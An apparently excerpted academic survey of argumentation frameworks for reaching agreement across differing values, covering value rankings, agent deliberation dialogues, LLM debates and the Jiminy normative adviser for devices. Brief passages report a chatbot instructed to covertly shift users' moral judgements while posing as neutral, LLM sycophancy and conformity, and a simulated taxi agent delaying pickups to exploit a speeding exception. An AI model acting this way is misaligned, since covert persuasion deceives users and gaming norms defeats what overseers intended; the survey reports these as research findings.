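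Later frameworks allow an argument to promote several values, and *Arguments About Values* (Verheij, 2013) lets people argue about which values a decision promotes or demotes. Neither change makes objective acceptability common. If every argument promotes a different value, an audience can always reject an argument that has an attacker by ranking the attacker's value first, which protects the attacker from every other argument. Then only unattacked arguments are acceptable under every ranking. A survived in the 2003 version because its attacker, B, had the same value as C, so nobody could strengthen B without strengthening C too.

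### Arguing about the ranking itself

So far each person has started with a fixed ranking. The philosopher John Searle objected that people usually work out their preferences while they are deciding what to do. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon therefore make the ranking part of the debate by letting an argument attack another argument's attack.

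They illustrate the idea with the weather. One person says that London will be dry because the BBC forecasts sunshine, and another says it will be wet because CNN forecasts rain. The two arguments attack each other. The first person adds that the BBC is more trustworthy, which cancels CNN's attack on the BBC forecast. The second replies that CNN has been more accurate according to the statistics, which cancels the BBC's attack on the CNN forecast. These two claims also attack each other, until the second person says that statistics are a better guide than instinct. That cancels the attack on the statistics, and the argument for rain wins.

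The claim "life outranks property" can enter a debate in the same way. It cancels every attack by an argument from property on an argument from life, and "property outranks life" cancels the attacks in the other direction. Modgil and Bench-Capon show how to translate the result back into one of Dung's original diagrams. They insert a new argument, "X defeats Y", into each attack, so that a claim about the ranking can attack an argument instead of an attack. An argument is objectively acceptable in Bench-Capon's sense exactly when it belongs to every preferred extension of the full translated diagram.

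The translation lets people defend such an argument without committing themselves to a ranking. Take the loop of three again, and suppose a woman wants to defend the argument from life. Her opponent says that the second property argument defeats it. She claims that life outranks property, and he has to answer that property outranks life. She then withdraws her claim and holds him to his. If property does come first, the first property argument defeats the second, on which he was relying. He loses by his own ranking, and she has not had to adopt one. (Agents can also use an exchange of arguments to choose an action together, which is a different task.)

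This makes precise Sen's hope that discussion will change how people rank their options, but it doesn't show that discussion will lead them to agree. The weather dispute ended because both speakers could see why statistics should rank above instinct. Christie and Coleman had no such shared reason for ranking life and property. The full diagram also needs a separate argument for every possible ranking, so its size grows explosively with the number of values, just as the checking does.

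### Measuring partial agreement

Parties often have to act before they agree on everything. *Disagree and Commit* (Kampik and Nieves, 2025) is named after a management practice in which colleagues argue, settle for rough agreement and then all carry out the decision. Kampik and Nieves measure how closely the parties agree.

The parties first choose a topic, the set of arguments they want to agree on. A proposal says which of these to accept. A party's satisfaction with it is the share of the topic on which proposal and party match, either because both accept an argument or because both leave it out. The degree of minimum agreement is the satisfaction of the least satisfied party under the proposal that treats that party best:

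$$\max_{S \subseteq T}\ \min_i\ \text{sat}_i(S)$$

where $T$ is the topic, $S$ is a proposal and $\text{sat}_i(S)$ is party *i*'s satisfaction with it. The degrees of mean and median agreement replace the lowest satisfaction with the mean or the median.

One of their examples has four arguments, each with its own value. Arguments *a* and *b* attack each other, *c* attacks *b*, and *d* attacks *c*. The first party ranks *a*'s value above *b*'s, the second ranks *b*'s above *a*'s, and the third ranks *c*'s above *d*'s. They have no other preferences. After deleting the attacks that fail, the first party accepts *a* and *d*, the second accepts *b* and *d*, and the third accepts *a*, *c* and *d*. The table shows how each party would rate the others' positions as proposals.

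| Proposal | First party | Second party | Third party | Lowest | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *d* | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| *b*, *d* | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/12 | 1/2 |
| *a*, *c*, *d* | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

No other proposal scores higher than the first party's position on any of the three measures, so the degrees of agreement are 1/2, 3/4 and 3/4. Kampik and Nieves also calculate how much each value contributes to the disagreement. If nobody had a preference involving *b*'s value, minimum agreement would rise from 1/2 to 3/4. The parties can use this to see where discussion might help most.

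These numbers can make people seem to agree more than they do. Two people who disagree about all four arguments in a topic still have a minimum agreement of 1/2, because a proposal can give each of them half of what they want. In the insulin case, after Christie adds D, the life-first and property-first audiences differ over two of the four arguments, and their minimum agreement is 3/4. After F, they differ over four of five and no longer agree that Hal may take the insulin, yet the score only falls to 3/5. If the topic is A alone, the score falls from 1 to 0. A group that has to choose an action should therefore limit the topic to the arguments that decide it.

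Kampik and Nieves then ask how far agreement can change when new arguments arrive. If every party accepts the whole topic, and no new argument attacks any of the arguments they accept, agreement stays complete, because the old defences still hold and no new ones are needed. This is sound, but the condition rules out the arguments that a determined opponent would bring, such as D, which attacked C directly, and F, which attacked A.

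For partial agreement, Kampik and Nieves give a limit on how low minimum agreement can fall, which becomes stricter the more of the topic all parties already accept. The limit relies on their claim that some proposal always agrees with even the least satisfied party on at least half the topic, rounded down. They argue for this from the case of two completely opposed parties, but it can fail with four. Suppose the topic has two arguments. One party accepts both, one accepts neither, and the other two each accept a different one. Every possible proposal is then the exact opposite of one party's position, so minimum agreement is zero.

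They also show how parties can protect an agreement by committing to it. In another example, three parties use different rules for accepting arguments, but each initially accepts all three arguments in the topic. When two self-contradictory arguments are added, minimum agreement drops from 1 to 1/3. It stays at 1 if the parties have promised to keep their earlier conclusions unless a new attacker has an independent defence, because two of them then keep conclusions they would have dropped under their own rules.

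To test less tidy cases, Kampik and Nieves generated random disputes among three simulated parties. They started each dispute with up to ten arguments and added between one and 15 more, with 30 runs for each number added. Median agreement changed least and minimum agreement most, especially when the topic grew along with the dispute. Adding more arguments did not clearly cause bigger changes. However, the simulated parties did not act strategically, and the new arguments attacked at random, whereas Christie chose his target.

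## A dialogue in which two agents argue until both accept an action

Bench-Capon's method starts from a complete list of arguments that everyone can see. But in most real decisions, each party knows things the other does not and has to choose what to mention. *Choosing persuasive arguments for action* (Black and Atkinson, 2011) describes a system for this situation. Two software agents hold a deliberation dialogue, in which they exchange arguments to try to agree on an action that reaches a shared goal. Each agent has its own ranking of values and its own arguments, and neither has to reveal all it knows.

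### Arguments for and against an action

An argument in this system has four parts: an action, the goal it would achieve, a value, and a sign. The sign is positive if the action promotes the value, which makes the argument one for the action, and negative if the action demotes it. "Let's have a picnic on Saturday, because it's cheap" is an argument for a picnic. Its goal is to do something together on Saturday, and its value is money.

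Attacks between arguments come from critical questions. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common patterns of everyday argument and the questions that test each one. Some questions about a proposed action concern facts, such as whether the circumstances are as the speaker describes them. Black and Atkinson assume that the agents have already settled these factual questions. They use five others, which the table groups by the attacks they produce.

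| Critical questions | Resulting attack |
|---|---|
| Is there another way to achieve the goal? Is there another way to promote the same value? | Arguments for different actions attack each other |
| Does the action have a side effect that demotes this value? Does it have one that demotes another value? | An argument against an action attacks every argument for it |
| Does the action promote some other value? | Arguments for the same action attack each other if their values differ |

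The bottom row is useful even though two people who want a picnic for different reasons do not disagree about the picnic. Black and Atkinson (2010) point out in *Agreeing what to do* that an agent may accept an action for one reason and not for another, and that knowing which reason worked helps the other agent decide what to propose next time.

Each agent uses its own ranking to decide which attacks succeed. An action is agreeable to an agent if at least one argument for it survives, given the agent's own arguments and everything the other agent has asserted so far. The agent first drops any argument for an action if it knows an objection to that action whose value it ranks at least as high as the argument's. From the remaining arguments, it keeps only those with the highest-ranked value. Black and Atkinson call that value the agent's winning value, and prove that an agent has at most one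 at a time. It need not be the agent's favourite value, since there may be no good argument from that one.

An argument records whether an action promotes a value, but not by how much. Ava and Ben could therefore agree on boiler Q in such a dialogue only if both counted its middling scores as enough to promote safety and low cost.

### Choosing what to say

The agents take turns and have four kinds of move. One agent opens the dialogue by naming the goal. After that, an agent can assert an argument, agree to an action, or make a close move to show that it wants to stop. The dialogue ends successfully after two agree moves in a row for the same action, and without agreement after two close moves in a row. Neither agent may repeat an argument that either has already asserted. An agent that agreed to an action without persuading the other must assert a new argument before it agrees to that action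 again.

On its turn, an agent makes the first of these moves that the rules allow:

1. Agree to an action that it finds agreeable.
2. Assert an argument for an action that it finds agreeable.
3. Assert an argument against an action that one of them has proposed and that it does not find agreeable.
4. Close.

An agent often has several arguments for the actions it likes. It asserts the one whose value is most likely to be the listener's winning value, even if a different value makes the action attractive to the speaker. To choose, it keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each value and lowers that score whenever the listener does not agree to an argument from that value.

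The size of the drop depends on which arguments and objections the speaker has left. A listener may reject a good argument because it prefers another action, and the speaker may know an objection that would change the listener's mind. So if the speaker has both unused objections and more arguments from the same value, it subtracts only 0.1. It subtracts 0.2 if it has only arguments left, and 0.4 if it has only objections left. If it has neither, the value cannot be the listener's winning value, and its score falls to 0. Black and Atkinson chose the amounts by hand and give no rule for raising a score.

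### One picnic, two reasons

In Black and Atkinson's example, two agents want to do something together on Saturday. The value "distance" means staying nearby, and "variety" means doing something they have not done recently.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Company, distance, variety, money | Money, variety, distance, company |
| Arguments for a picnic | Company, distance, money | None |
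| Arguments for a restaurant | Company | None |
| Arguments against | None | Picnic: variety. Restaurant: distance |

Agent 1 begins by guessing that Agent 2 is much like itself. It gives company a score of 1, distance 0.9, and variety and money 0.8 each.

Agent 2 opens the dialogue. Agent 1 finds both activities agreeable because both offer company, and it proposes the restaurant for that reason. Agent 2 ranks company last, so it objects that the restaurant is far away. Agent 1 lowers its score for company to 0.8 and proposes a picnic because the spot is close. Agent 2 ranks variety above distance and objects that a picnic would be nothing new. Agent 1 lowers its score for distance to 0.7. (By Black and Atkinson's rule it should fall to 0, but Agent 1 has no more arguments about distance anyway.) Agent 1 points out that a picnic is cheap. Agent 2 ranks money first, so its objection about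 variety no longer defeats the proposal, and Agent 2 agrees. Agent 1 agrees too, and the dialogue ends.

Agent 1 is going for the company, and Agent 2 is going because it costs little. This is the same kind of agreement that Ava and Ben had on boiler X. But the agents could not have found it by comparing lists of acceptable options at the start, because Agent 2's list was empty until Agent 1 told it something it did not know.

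### Objections that nobody mentions

Every dialogue ends, because the agents have a finite number of arguments and cannot repeat them. Black and Atkinson also prove that any action the agents agree on is agreeable to both at that moment, and that if some action is agreeable to both when the dialogue ends, they will have reached an agreement. In both results, whether an action is agreeable to an agent depends only on what that agent has heard by then.

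A badly chosen argument can therefore prevent an agreement. In an example from *Agreeing what to do*, an agent has two arguments for the same action and picks the one that the listener finds weak. The listener responds with an objection so strong that the speaker also gives up on the action. If the speaker had used the other argument, the listener would have agreed. Scoring the listener's values is meant to prevent this. Suppose both agents would find some action agreeable if they pooled all their arguments. Black and Atkinson prove that the agents will reach an agreement if, at some point, one of them finds that action agreeable and knows which value would persuade the other agent.

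The agreement may still be poor. Black and Atkinson show this with an abstract example, adapted here to a day out for Ava and Ben. Ava cares most about quiet, then fun, then learning, then cost. Ben cares most about cost, then fun, then learning, then quiet. Ava knows that the museum is educational and that parking at the beach is expensive. Ben knows that the beach is fun and that it gets crowded. He proposes the beach because it is fun. Ava ranks fun above learning and cost, so she agrees.

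If they had told each other everything, both would have chosen the museum. Ava would have refused the beach because of the crowds, and Ben because of the parking. Neither lied, but each left out a fact that seemed unimportant, and the strategy never makes an agent volunteer an objection to an action it is happy with. Black and Atkinson accept that their strategy is unsuitable when the outcome must be one both parties would accept with full information. They think it may be enough when the parties just need to agree on something.

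### 1.8 million simulated dialogues

In *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, Black and Bentley (2011) simulated 1.8 million dialogues to find out how often they succeed. In each run, a program gave the two agents random rankings of between two and ten values and let them discuss between two and ten actions. For every pair of action and value there are two possible arguments, one for the action and one against. The program drew some of these at random and split them equally between the agents. Black and Bentley tried every possible number of arguments, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The strategy they describe leaves out the scores for the listener's values, so their results do not show whether modelling the listener helps.

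Black and Bentley compared the dialogues with a simpler method in which each agent lists the actions it finds agreeable at the start and the two choose one on both lists. This resembles Sen's intersection, but it intersects lists of acceptable actions instead of comparisons between actions. To score an outcome, they asked whether each agent would still find the action agreeable if it knew all the arguments held by both. An action scored 3 if both would, 2 if only one would, and 1 if neither would. A failure to agree scored 0.

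The intersection was empty in more than half of the runs, while up to 90% of dialogues ended in agreement, depending on the setting. Whenever the intersection contained an action, the dialogue from the same starting point also ended in agreement. The intersection gave the better outcome in under 3% of runs at every setting. Agreements reached by dialogue were also more likely to score 3 than those found by intersection. The dialogue's advantage was smallest when the agents had only two actions to choose from, and the two methods then tied more often than the dialogue won. Dialogues also grew much longer as the number of arguments rose, which matters if the agents have to decide quickly.

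This is good evidence that exchanging arguments helps, but the intersection was a weak baseline. It was based only on what each agent knew at the start, and when it contained several actions, Black and Bentley gave it the score of the worst one. A harder test would have compared the dialogue with a method in which the agents pool all their arguments and then intersect their lists. By definition, that method scores 3 whenever any action can. Compared with pooling, the dialogue would let agents keep most of their arguments to themselves and sometimes agree when, with full information, they would have found no action acceptable to both.

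That second advantage has a drawback. Once more than about 80% of the possible arguments were available (95% with only two values), agreements that scored 1 became more common than those that scored 2. Black and Bentley warn that an action agreed in these conditions is likely to be one that neither agent would accept if it knew everything. Like Ava and Ben at the beach, the agents agreed because they had not heard the objections.

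In *Arguing from similar positions*, Murphy, Black and Luck (2016) explain why this happens when arguments are plentiful. If every possible argument is present, then for each argument that an action promotes fairness, there is another that it demotes fairness. The objection prevails in a tie, so an agent who knew every argument would find no action agreeable. Murphy and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since an agent should have worked out beforehand whether an action is fair or unfair. So the warning is less worrying for real disputes than it sounds, although the problem arises in the beach example with only four arguments.

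In Black and Bentley's simulation, the agents never started with an argument in common. Murphy and colleagues reran it with about 5.5 million dialogues and varied how much the agents' arguments overlapped. Contrary to their expectation, agents who knew similar things agreed less often. With ten values, agents with identical arguments reached agreement up to nearly 50 percentage points less often than agents with none in common. With two values, the gap was at most about 15 points. If both agents already know every argument that either can make, talking changes nothing, and they agree only if they agreed at the start. However, Murphy and colleagues didn't measure how good the agreements were, so some of the extra agreements between agents who knew different things may have been bad ones.

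All of these results come from invented disputes. Black and Bentley acknowledge, as do Murphy and colleagues, that nobody knows whether real disputes contain a similar mix of arguments. The system also handles only two agents, both of which follow the same strategy, share a goal and agree on the facts. Even under these conditions, it cannot resolve a simple deadlock in which each agent has one argument for a different action and ranks the value its own action promotes above the other's. In *Agreeing what to do*, Black and Atkinson suggest a further dialogue in which the agents bargain over their rankings. If the agents rank three values in opposite orders, both might move the middle value to first place. Black and Atkinson had not yet built this dialogue.

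### Reasoning with a person instead of persuading them

A person using an AI system is unlikely to start by stating a clear ranking of their values. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil therefore propose in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024) that people and language models hold inquiry dialogues, in which they reason together towards a well-supported answer. Most formal work on argument has focused on persuasion, where each side builds its own case and attacks the other's. In an inquiry, two participants can build an argument together, and either may attack their own arguments.

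One example is a program that helps a user choose a holiday. It suggests beach resorts in Dubai and Miami, both of which fit the user's budget and taste. The user prefers Miami, and the program asks why. The user replies that Amnesty International has reported unethical labour practices in Dubai. The program has learned that the user cares about how workers are treated, and it can take this into account next time.

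In another example, a user wants to ban abortion because all humans have a right to life. The program asks about a woman's right to choose, and the user says the right to life comes first. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues suggest the program could also ask about the death penalty. A user who supports it would have to give up one of the two positions or make an exception to the right to life. The researchers insist that the program should explore the user's reasoning without pushing towards a particular answer, but their own example shows how hard this is. When the conversation turns to the consequences of legalising or banning abortion, the program offers studies showing that the right to choose reduces poverty, and articles discussing those studies, but no evidence for the other side.

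In 2024, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues found that language models could recognise common patterns of argument but confused similar ones and were poor at identifying which critical question an argument was answering. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the winning entry in a competition to generate critical questions with language models. The entry's templates for arguments from values cover the agent's other values and the link between the action and the value it is supposed to promote, much like Black and Atkinson's questions. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), one model questions another about its moral reasoning. The questioner matches the reasoning to one of thirteen common patterns, then adapts that pattern's standard questions to the people and stakes in the dilemma.

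### Language models in the discussion

Language models can also argue with each other about what is right. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate who was to blame in 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each debate lasted up to four rounds. When two models answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on 53% to 66% of the disputes, depending on the pair, and on another 25% to 39% in later rounds.

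Another model then labelled the values in each explanation. The overlap between the two models' values rose by 30% to 60% in debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, but by only 6% to 17% in debates where they never agreed. Unlike the agents who planned a picnic, these models tended to give more similar reasons as they converged on a verdict. But the labels are rough, since when a person labelled 100 of the same explanations, the overlap with the model's labels averaged only 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1.

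The agreement also may not have come from good arguments. GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes when the models answered at the same time, but it tended to conform to what the others had already said when they answered one after another. A designer could therefore change the verdict by changing which model answers first.

Developers can also train models to agree. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) gave two copies of a model opposing personas, such as a cost-minimiser and a quality-maximiser. The copies discussed a dilemma for up to seven turns, and after each turn a separate judge model checked whether they had agreed on a concrete plan. The model being trained got no reward if they never agreed. Otherwise, the judge scored a summary of the plan for "Collective Agency", a standard that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and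 vitality. Anantaprayoon and colleagues report that training made the model much better at resolving conflicts without harming its general abilities.

It is less clear that either persona achieved its goals. Black and Atkinson's agents agree only to actions that their own rankings support, and each must state its agreement. Here a judge decides whether the two personas have agreed, and the score measures the plan against a standard that is neither persona's own, so a model could earn a high reward by conceding too much.

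In *ARGSBASE*, Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026) describe a system that lets a user discuss a topic with two language models while a third moderates. The user speaks at least once every three turns. A fourth model displays a running summary beside the conversation, with points of agreement, open questions and a map of the main arguments. At first the moderator did not reliably enforce the rules on turns, so Turkstra and colleagues wrote some of them into ordinary code.

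Twelve people recruited online tried ArgsBase on topics of their choice, such as whether students should use AI for schoolwork. All of them said it was easy to use and helped them consider several perspectives, and eleven wanted to use a system like it again. But one found that the models' replies sometimes matched the user's views too closely. Turkstra and colleagues accept that the models may be sycophantic, or may disagree only superficially to appear opposed. They did not compare ArgsBase with an ordinary chatbot or test whether anyone made a better decision. The system also has only one human participant, so its list of agreed points cannot show that two people with different values would accept the same action.

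### Questions that steer

ArgsBase's users could see that the models were making arguments. A chatbot that only asks questions can steer people less visibly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers told a chatbot to act as a neutral ethics coach while secretly pushing people's ratings of immoral events up or down. They instructed it to persuade through questions and comparisons, and never to mention which way it was pushing. The conversations had lasting effects on people's moral judgements. To the user, this persuasion could look much like the inquiry that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues recommend.

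A model with no hidden aim can still change how people rank their values. For *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), researchers told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to act as a "thinking partner" and leave any recommendation to the user. People who discussed a dilemma with one of them temporarily shifted their priorities towards more personal concerns, compared with people who read an AI-written response but could not reply. A model that helps two parties explore a disagreement may therefore alter the rankings it is supposed to work with.

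People can change the values they state without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered 572 participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed how much people chose to give.

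## An adviser that weighs the norms of manufacturer, law and user

The agents that planned a picnic could keep talking until both accepted a plan, but most devices can't do that. If a smart speaker overhears someone planning an attack, it can't consult its owner, its manufacturer and the legislature before deciding whether to alert the police. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a component that recommends an action based on norms these stakeholders supplied beforehand. The component is called a Jiminy, after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. It can restrict the actions of a device that has no ethical reasoning of its own, or advise a device that has some.

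### Norms instead of moral theories

Liao and colleagues represent each stakeholder by a set of norms, which are rules that apply under certain conditions. A regulative norm creates an obligation, such as protecting the privacy of people whose data a device collects. A constitutive norm makes one thing count as another. For example, a signature on a document that states terms counts as a contract. The contract is an institutional fact, which exists only because of the norm. A permissive norm makes an exception, such as allowing someone who must normally keep a client's secrets to reveal them if the client threatens other people.

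A stakeholder doesn't have to give its reasons for a norm. A manufacturer worried about its image and a user who believes in a right to privacy can submit the same norm. In the simplest case, each fills in a table by ticking what the device should do in each situation. The Jiminy therefore doesn't need the value labels or rankings that Bench-Capon's method relies on.

The stakeholders do have to share a vocabulary, accept the same observations from the device's sensors, and use one list of which conclusions conflict. They also have to foresee the situations in which the device will need advice. Liao and colleagues accept this limit, pointing out that legislators can't foresee everything either, and amend the law when they recognise a new threat.

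An argument starts from observed facts, applies any constitutive norms that fit, and may end with one regulative or permissive norm. Facts take priority over institutional facts, and institutional facts over obligations, so nobody can infer that a company is registered merely because it ought to be. Permissions are exceptions to obligations, so they also take priority over them. Two obligations normally have equal priority, so when they conflict, the Jiminy has a dilemma.

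Stakeholders can also disagree about institutional facts, such as whether an overheard remark counts as blasphemy. This resembles a disagreement about how to interpret a value, and it can lead to a dispute about whether to call the police. The Jiminy concentrates on disputes about what to do.

### The speaker detects a threat

In the main example, a company registered in Norway has made a smart speaker. The speaker collects data from its users and has found signs of a grave danger to society. The stakeholders have supplied six norms.

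| Stakeholder | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The company made the device | The device should comply with the law |
| Law | The company does business in Norway | It should comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
| User | The device collects data | It should protect users' privacy |
| User | The device has information about a grave danger | It should report this to the authorities |
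| Manufacturer | The device detects a possible grave danger | It should collect data without asking permission |
| Manufacturer | The company is registered in Norway | This counts as doing business there |

Liao and colleagues also specify which arguments conflict. Protecting privacy conflicts with complying with the law, reporting the danger and collecting data without permission. Collecting data without permission also conflicts with complying with the law and with the GDPR. Some attacks go only one way; for instance, the argument for privacy attacks the argument for reporting, but not the reverse.

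The Jiminy first works out each stakeholder's obligations separately. If these were compatible, it would recommend them all. Here the law's norms require legal compliance, and the manufacturer's require collecting data. The user's norms on privacy and reporting conflict, and privacy prevails because reporting can't attack it. Each of the three obligations conflicts with the other two.

The first way to resolve the dilemma is to put all the stakeholders' arguments into one graph. This adds attacks between stakeholders but no new arguments. Two defensible positions remain, which Dung calls preferred extensions. One is to collect data and report the danger, and the other is to protect privacy. Neither includes legal compliance, because only privacy could defend it against the argument for collecting data, and privacy conflicts with it too. Liao and colleagues count the law's conflicts as solved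 at this step, but only because both positions exclude legal compliance.

The second way is to combine the norms themselves, so that one argument can draw on several stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm establishes that the company does business in Norway, and the law's norm then requires it to comply with the GDPR. This argument, which neither stakeholder could have built alone, attacks the argument for collecting data and so defends legal compliance, making it acceptable again. But there are now three positions instead of two, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the dilemma worse.

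To show that combining norms can help, they replace the GDPR norm with a permission for companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. The combined norms now produce an argument for this permission, and it outranks any obligation. In their model it defeats both the argument for privacy and the argument for collecting data, so the only remaining position is to comply with the law and report the danger. The defeat of the argument for collecting data is hard to justify in plain terms, since a company that need not protect privacy has less reason to ask for consent. Without that defeat, the speaker would collect data without consent and report the danger. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on how the conflicts between arguments were defined.

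In the original example, the Jiminy has to use the third way, applying its own priority rules. If a device collects data, the law takes priority over the manufacturer. If there is a grave danger, the law takes priority over the user, and if there is no such danger, the user takes priority over the law. The first two rules apply here. Under them, the arguments for privacy and for collecting data no longer attack legal compliance, and the attack on the GDPR argument is also removed. Legal compliance then defeats the argument for collecting data.

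| Step | Change to the graph | Positions left |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the arguments | Adds attacks between stakeholders | Collect data and report; or protect privacy |
| Combine the norms | Adds the GDPR argument and its attacks | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report; or collect data and report; or comply with the GDPR and protect privacy |
| Apply the priority rules | Removes some attacks and reverses one | Comply with the law and the GDPR, and report |

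If the speaker had established that there was no danger, the same rules would have ranked the user's norms above the law's, and the adviser would have recommended protecting privacy and complying with the GDPR.

### What the speaker can explain

The graph also provides an explanation. The speaker should report the danger because a norm requires it and the only argument against reporting, which is based on privacy, is defeated. The argument from legal compliance defeats it because the danger triggered the rule that puts the law above the user. Liao and colleagues want explanations to be contrastive, because people usually ask why a device did one thing instead of another. They suggest presenting the explanation as a dialogue in which a person questions one argument at a time.

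Tracing the arguments in this way shows that the specific duty to report came from the user, even though the user's own norms had favoured privacy until the other stakeholders' arguments were added. The speaker must also comply with a data protection law while giving up on protecting privacy, because the list of conflicts treats privacy as incompatible with obeying the law. A user could reasonably object to that list. But a user who asks why the law should come first will learn only that the rule applies when there is a danger, not what justifies the rule.

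### An agreement or a ruling?

Liao and colleagues say little about who writes the priority rules. In a footnote, they call the source of the rules "domain specific" and assume that the rules are given. Yet in the main example, these rules settle everything that the stakeholders' own norms could not.

An earlier version of the design relied on a ranking of values instead. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) imagine a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. The parents want it to alert them and not the police, the manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy, and the law requires a call to the police. The child's norms allow for medical use, but the house has observed that the smoking is recreational. The design compares the two remaining positions using a fixed ranking of six values, with legality at the top.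 One method of comparing sets of values favours calling the police, and another produces a tie.

In the 2019 paper, certification authorities were expected to supply such rankings when approving a device for sale, although users might choose their own for less critical systems. The paper listed choosing a ranking and treating stakeholders fairly as open challenges. For example, a stakeholder who submits norms last, after seeing everyone else's, could have an unfair advantage.

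The 2023 version drops the fixed ranking because the stakeholders may not agree on one. Rules that depend on context should be easier to accept, since a user whose norms give way to the law in an emergency can still take priority at other times. Liao and colleagues also use these rules only as a last resort. They suggest that in sensitive applications, stakeholders might agree to accept the recommendation from the earliest step that resolves the dilemma, so that nobody would gain from a priority rule unless the other steps had failed.

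They also see the rules as a check on stakeholders who write norms to suit themselves, and they guard against one obvious abuse. Suppose a rule puts the law first in life-threatening situations, and the stakeholders disagree about whether a situation is life-threatening. The Jiminy assesses that question before it applies the rule, so the law's side can't win the argument by using the priority the rule would give it.

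In an extended abstract, also called *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues argue against having the stakeholders settle their conflicts before the device goes on sale, because the stakeholders can change during its lifetime. Keeping their norms separate lets a designer add or remove a stakeholder and trace who supported each decision.

These are good reasons for having priority rules, but they don't show that the parties accept the rules. Liao and colleagues compare stakeholders to countries, none of which ranks above the others. But they note that each country has its own legal code for cross-border cases, while a Jiminy has a single set of priority rules for everyone. A country can change its code through its parliament, but a manufacturer or user who dislikes the Jiminy's rules has no equivalent way to change them.

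The third step therefore produces a ruling. It would be an agreement on procedure if the stakeholders accepted the rules in advance, as Ava and Ben might agree to let a plumber decide, but the design has no stage for this. The earlier steps don't guarantee practical agreement either, because an argument can be "accepted" in the graph whether or not any stakeholder consents to the action. For example, the GDPR argument used the manufacturer's own norm about registration to oppose the manufacturer's wish to collect data.

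Liao and colleagues mention that users could have a switch to turn the Jiminy off. This would let users refuse a ruling, but the device would also no longer be bound by everyone else's norms. If the priority rules leave several conflicting positions, the Jiminy might let the device choose freely or recommend the obligations from a compatible group of positions. Liao and colleagues don't say which is better, because they think it depends on the device and the situation.

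### Tests and later designs

The evidence for the Jiminy consists of proofs and worked examples. The proofs show, among other things, that no defensible position contains contradictory obligations. The 2023 paper reports no trial with a device or with real stakeholders. Liao and colleagues say in the abstract that, apart from the engineering problems, the shortcomings of any such method are still hard to evaluate. One of the engineering problems is speed, since the number of candidate positions can grow exponentially from one step to the next. Liao and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could use the best recommendation it has when time runs out.

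*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) identifies further problems. The Jiminy recommends actions before it sees their consequences, so it may choose a permitted action that makes a worse violation unavoidable later. It also requires stakeholders to put everything they know into their models. A manufacturer might have to reveal trade secrets, and other stakeholders could use its arguments against it. Black and Atkinson's agents could choose what to mention, but here a stakeholder can protect itself only by putting very little into its model.

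Alcaraz's alternative uses the stakeholders' models only while a program is learning by trial and error. After each move, it weighs the models' arguments about whether any norm has an exception in the current situation, and penalizes the program if it broke a norm that still applies. A designer can remove the models from the finished product, which keeps their contents private, and reconnect them to investigate an accident. If two arguments attack each other and neither prevails, a fixed order of stakeholders still decides between them.

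Alcaraz tested this on a simulated taxi in a 10-by-10 grid. The stakeholders were a taxi company and law enforcement, and the three norms prohibited driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi scored 77 out of a possible 79 points and had learned to avoid violations. In a version with no penalty for delay before the pick-up, it reached the maximum score, partly by waiting until evening, when an exception for late passengers allowed it to speed. The taxi had obeyed the norms as written, but the company presumably didn't intend its exception to reward delay. The test also doesn't show whether a fixed order of stakeholders is acceptable, because no two arguments attacked each other, so the order was never needed.

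A different approach is to make the priorities more systematic. *CAVA* (2026), by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, describes a garden sprinkler that serves two values, keeping the garden watered and conserving water. Watering normally comes first, so the sprinkler runs. When it rains, that priority no longer applies, because the rain waters the garden and leaving the sprinkler off satisfies both values. If the instructions for two contexts conflict, those for the more specific context override the others. This gives a principled reason to prefer one priority rule to another, though it doesn't help when neither context is more specific. CAVA also covers only one agent's values. McKinlay and colleagues leave for future work both the software and the question of how agents could negotiate and combine their values.

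Two designs address the conflicts in other ways. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) uses weights in arguments about conflicting principles, so somebody has to set the weights. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) can modify a norm as well as keep or remove it, which allows a compromise that a choice between two stakeholders would rule out.

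*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to asking for consent. A language model plays the person who must decide, the person most affected and a third party. Each states a position, responds to the others and then restates its view. A moderator eventually drafts a proposal that addresses all their requests for changes, and each votes to accept or reject it. This replaces the priority rule with a search for something all three will accept, but the model casts the votes, and the real stakeholders might vote differently.

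## Trades between negotiators who care about different things

Negotiators who care about different things can trade, each giving up something that matters more to the other. Ava might get her safe boiler by letting Ben choose a cheap kitchen. The smart speaker's stakeholders can't offer each other anything, and only submit their norms and receive a recommendation.

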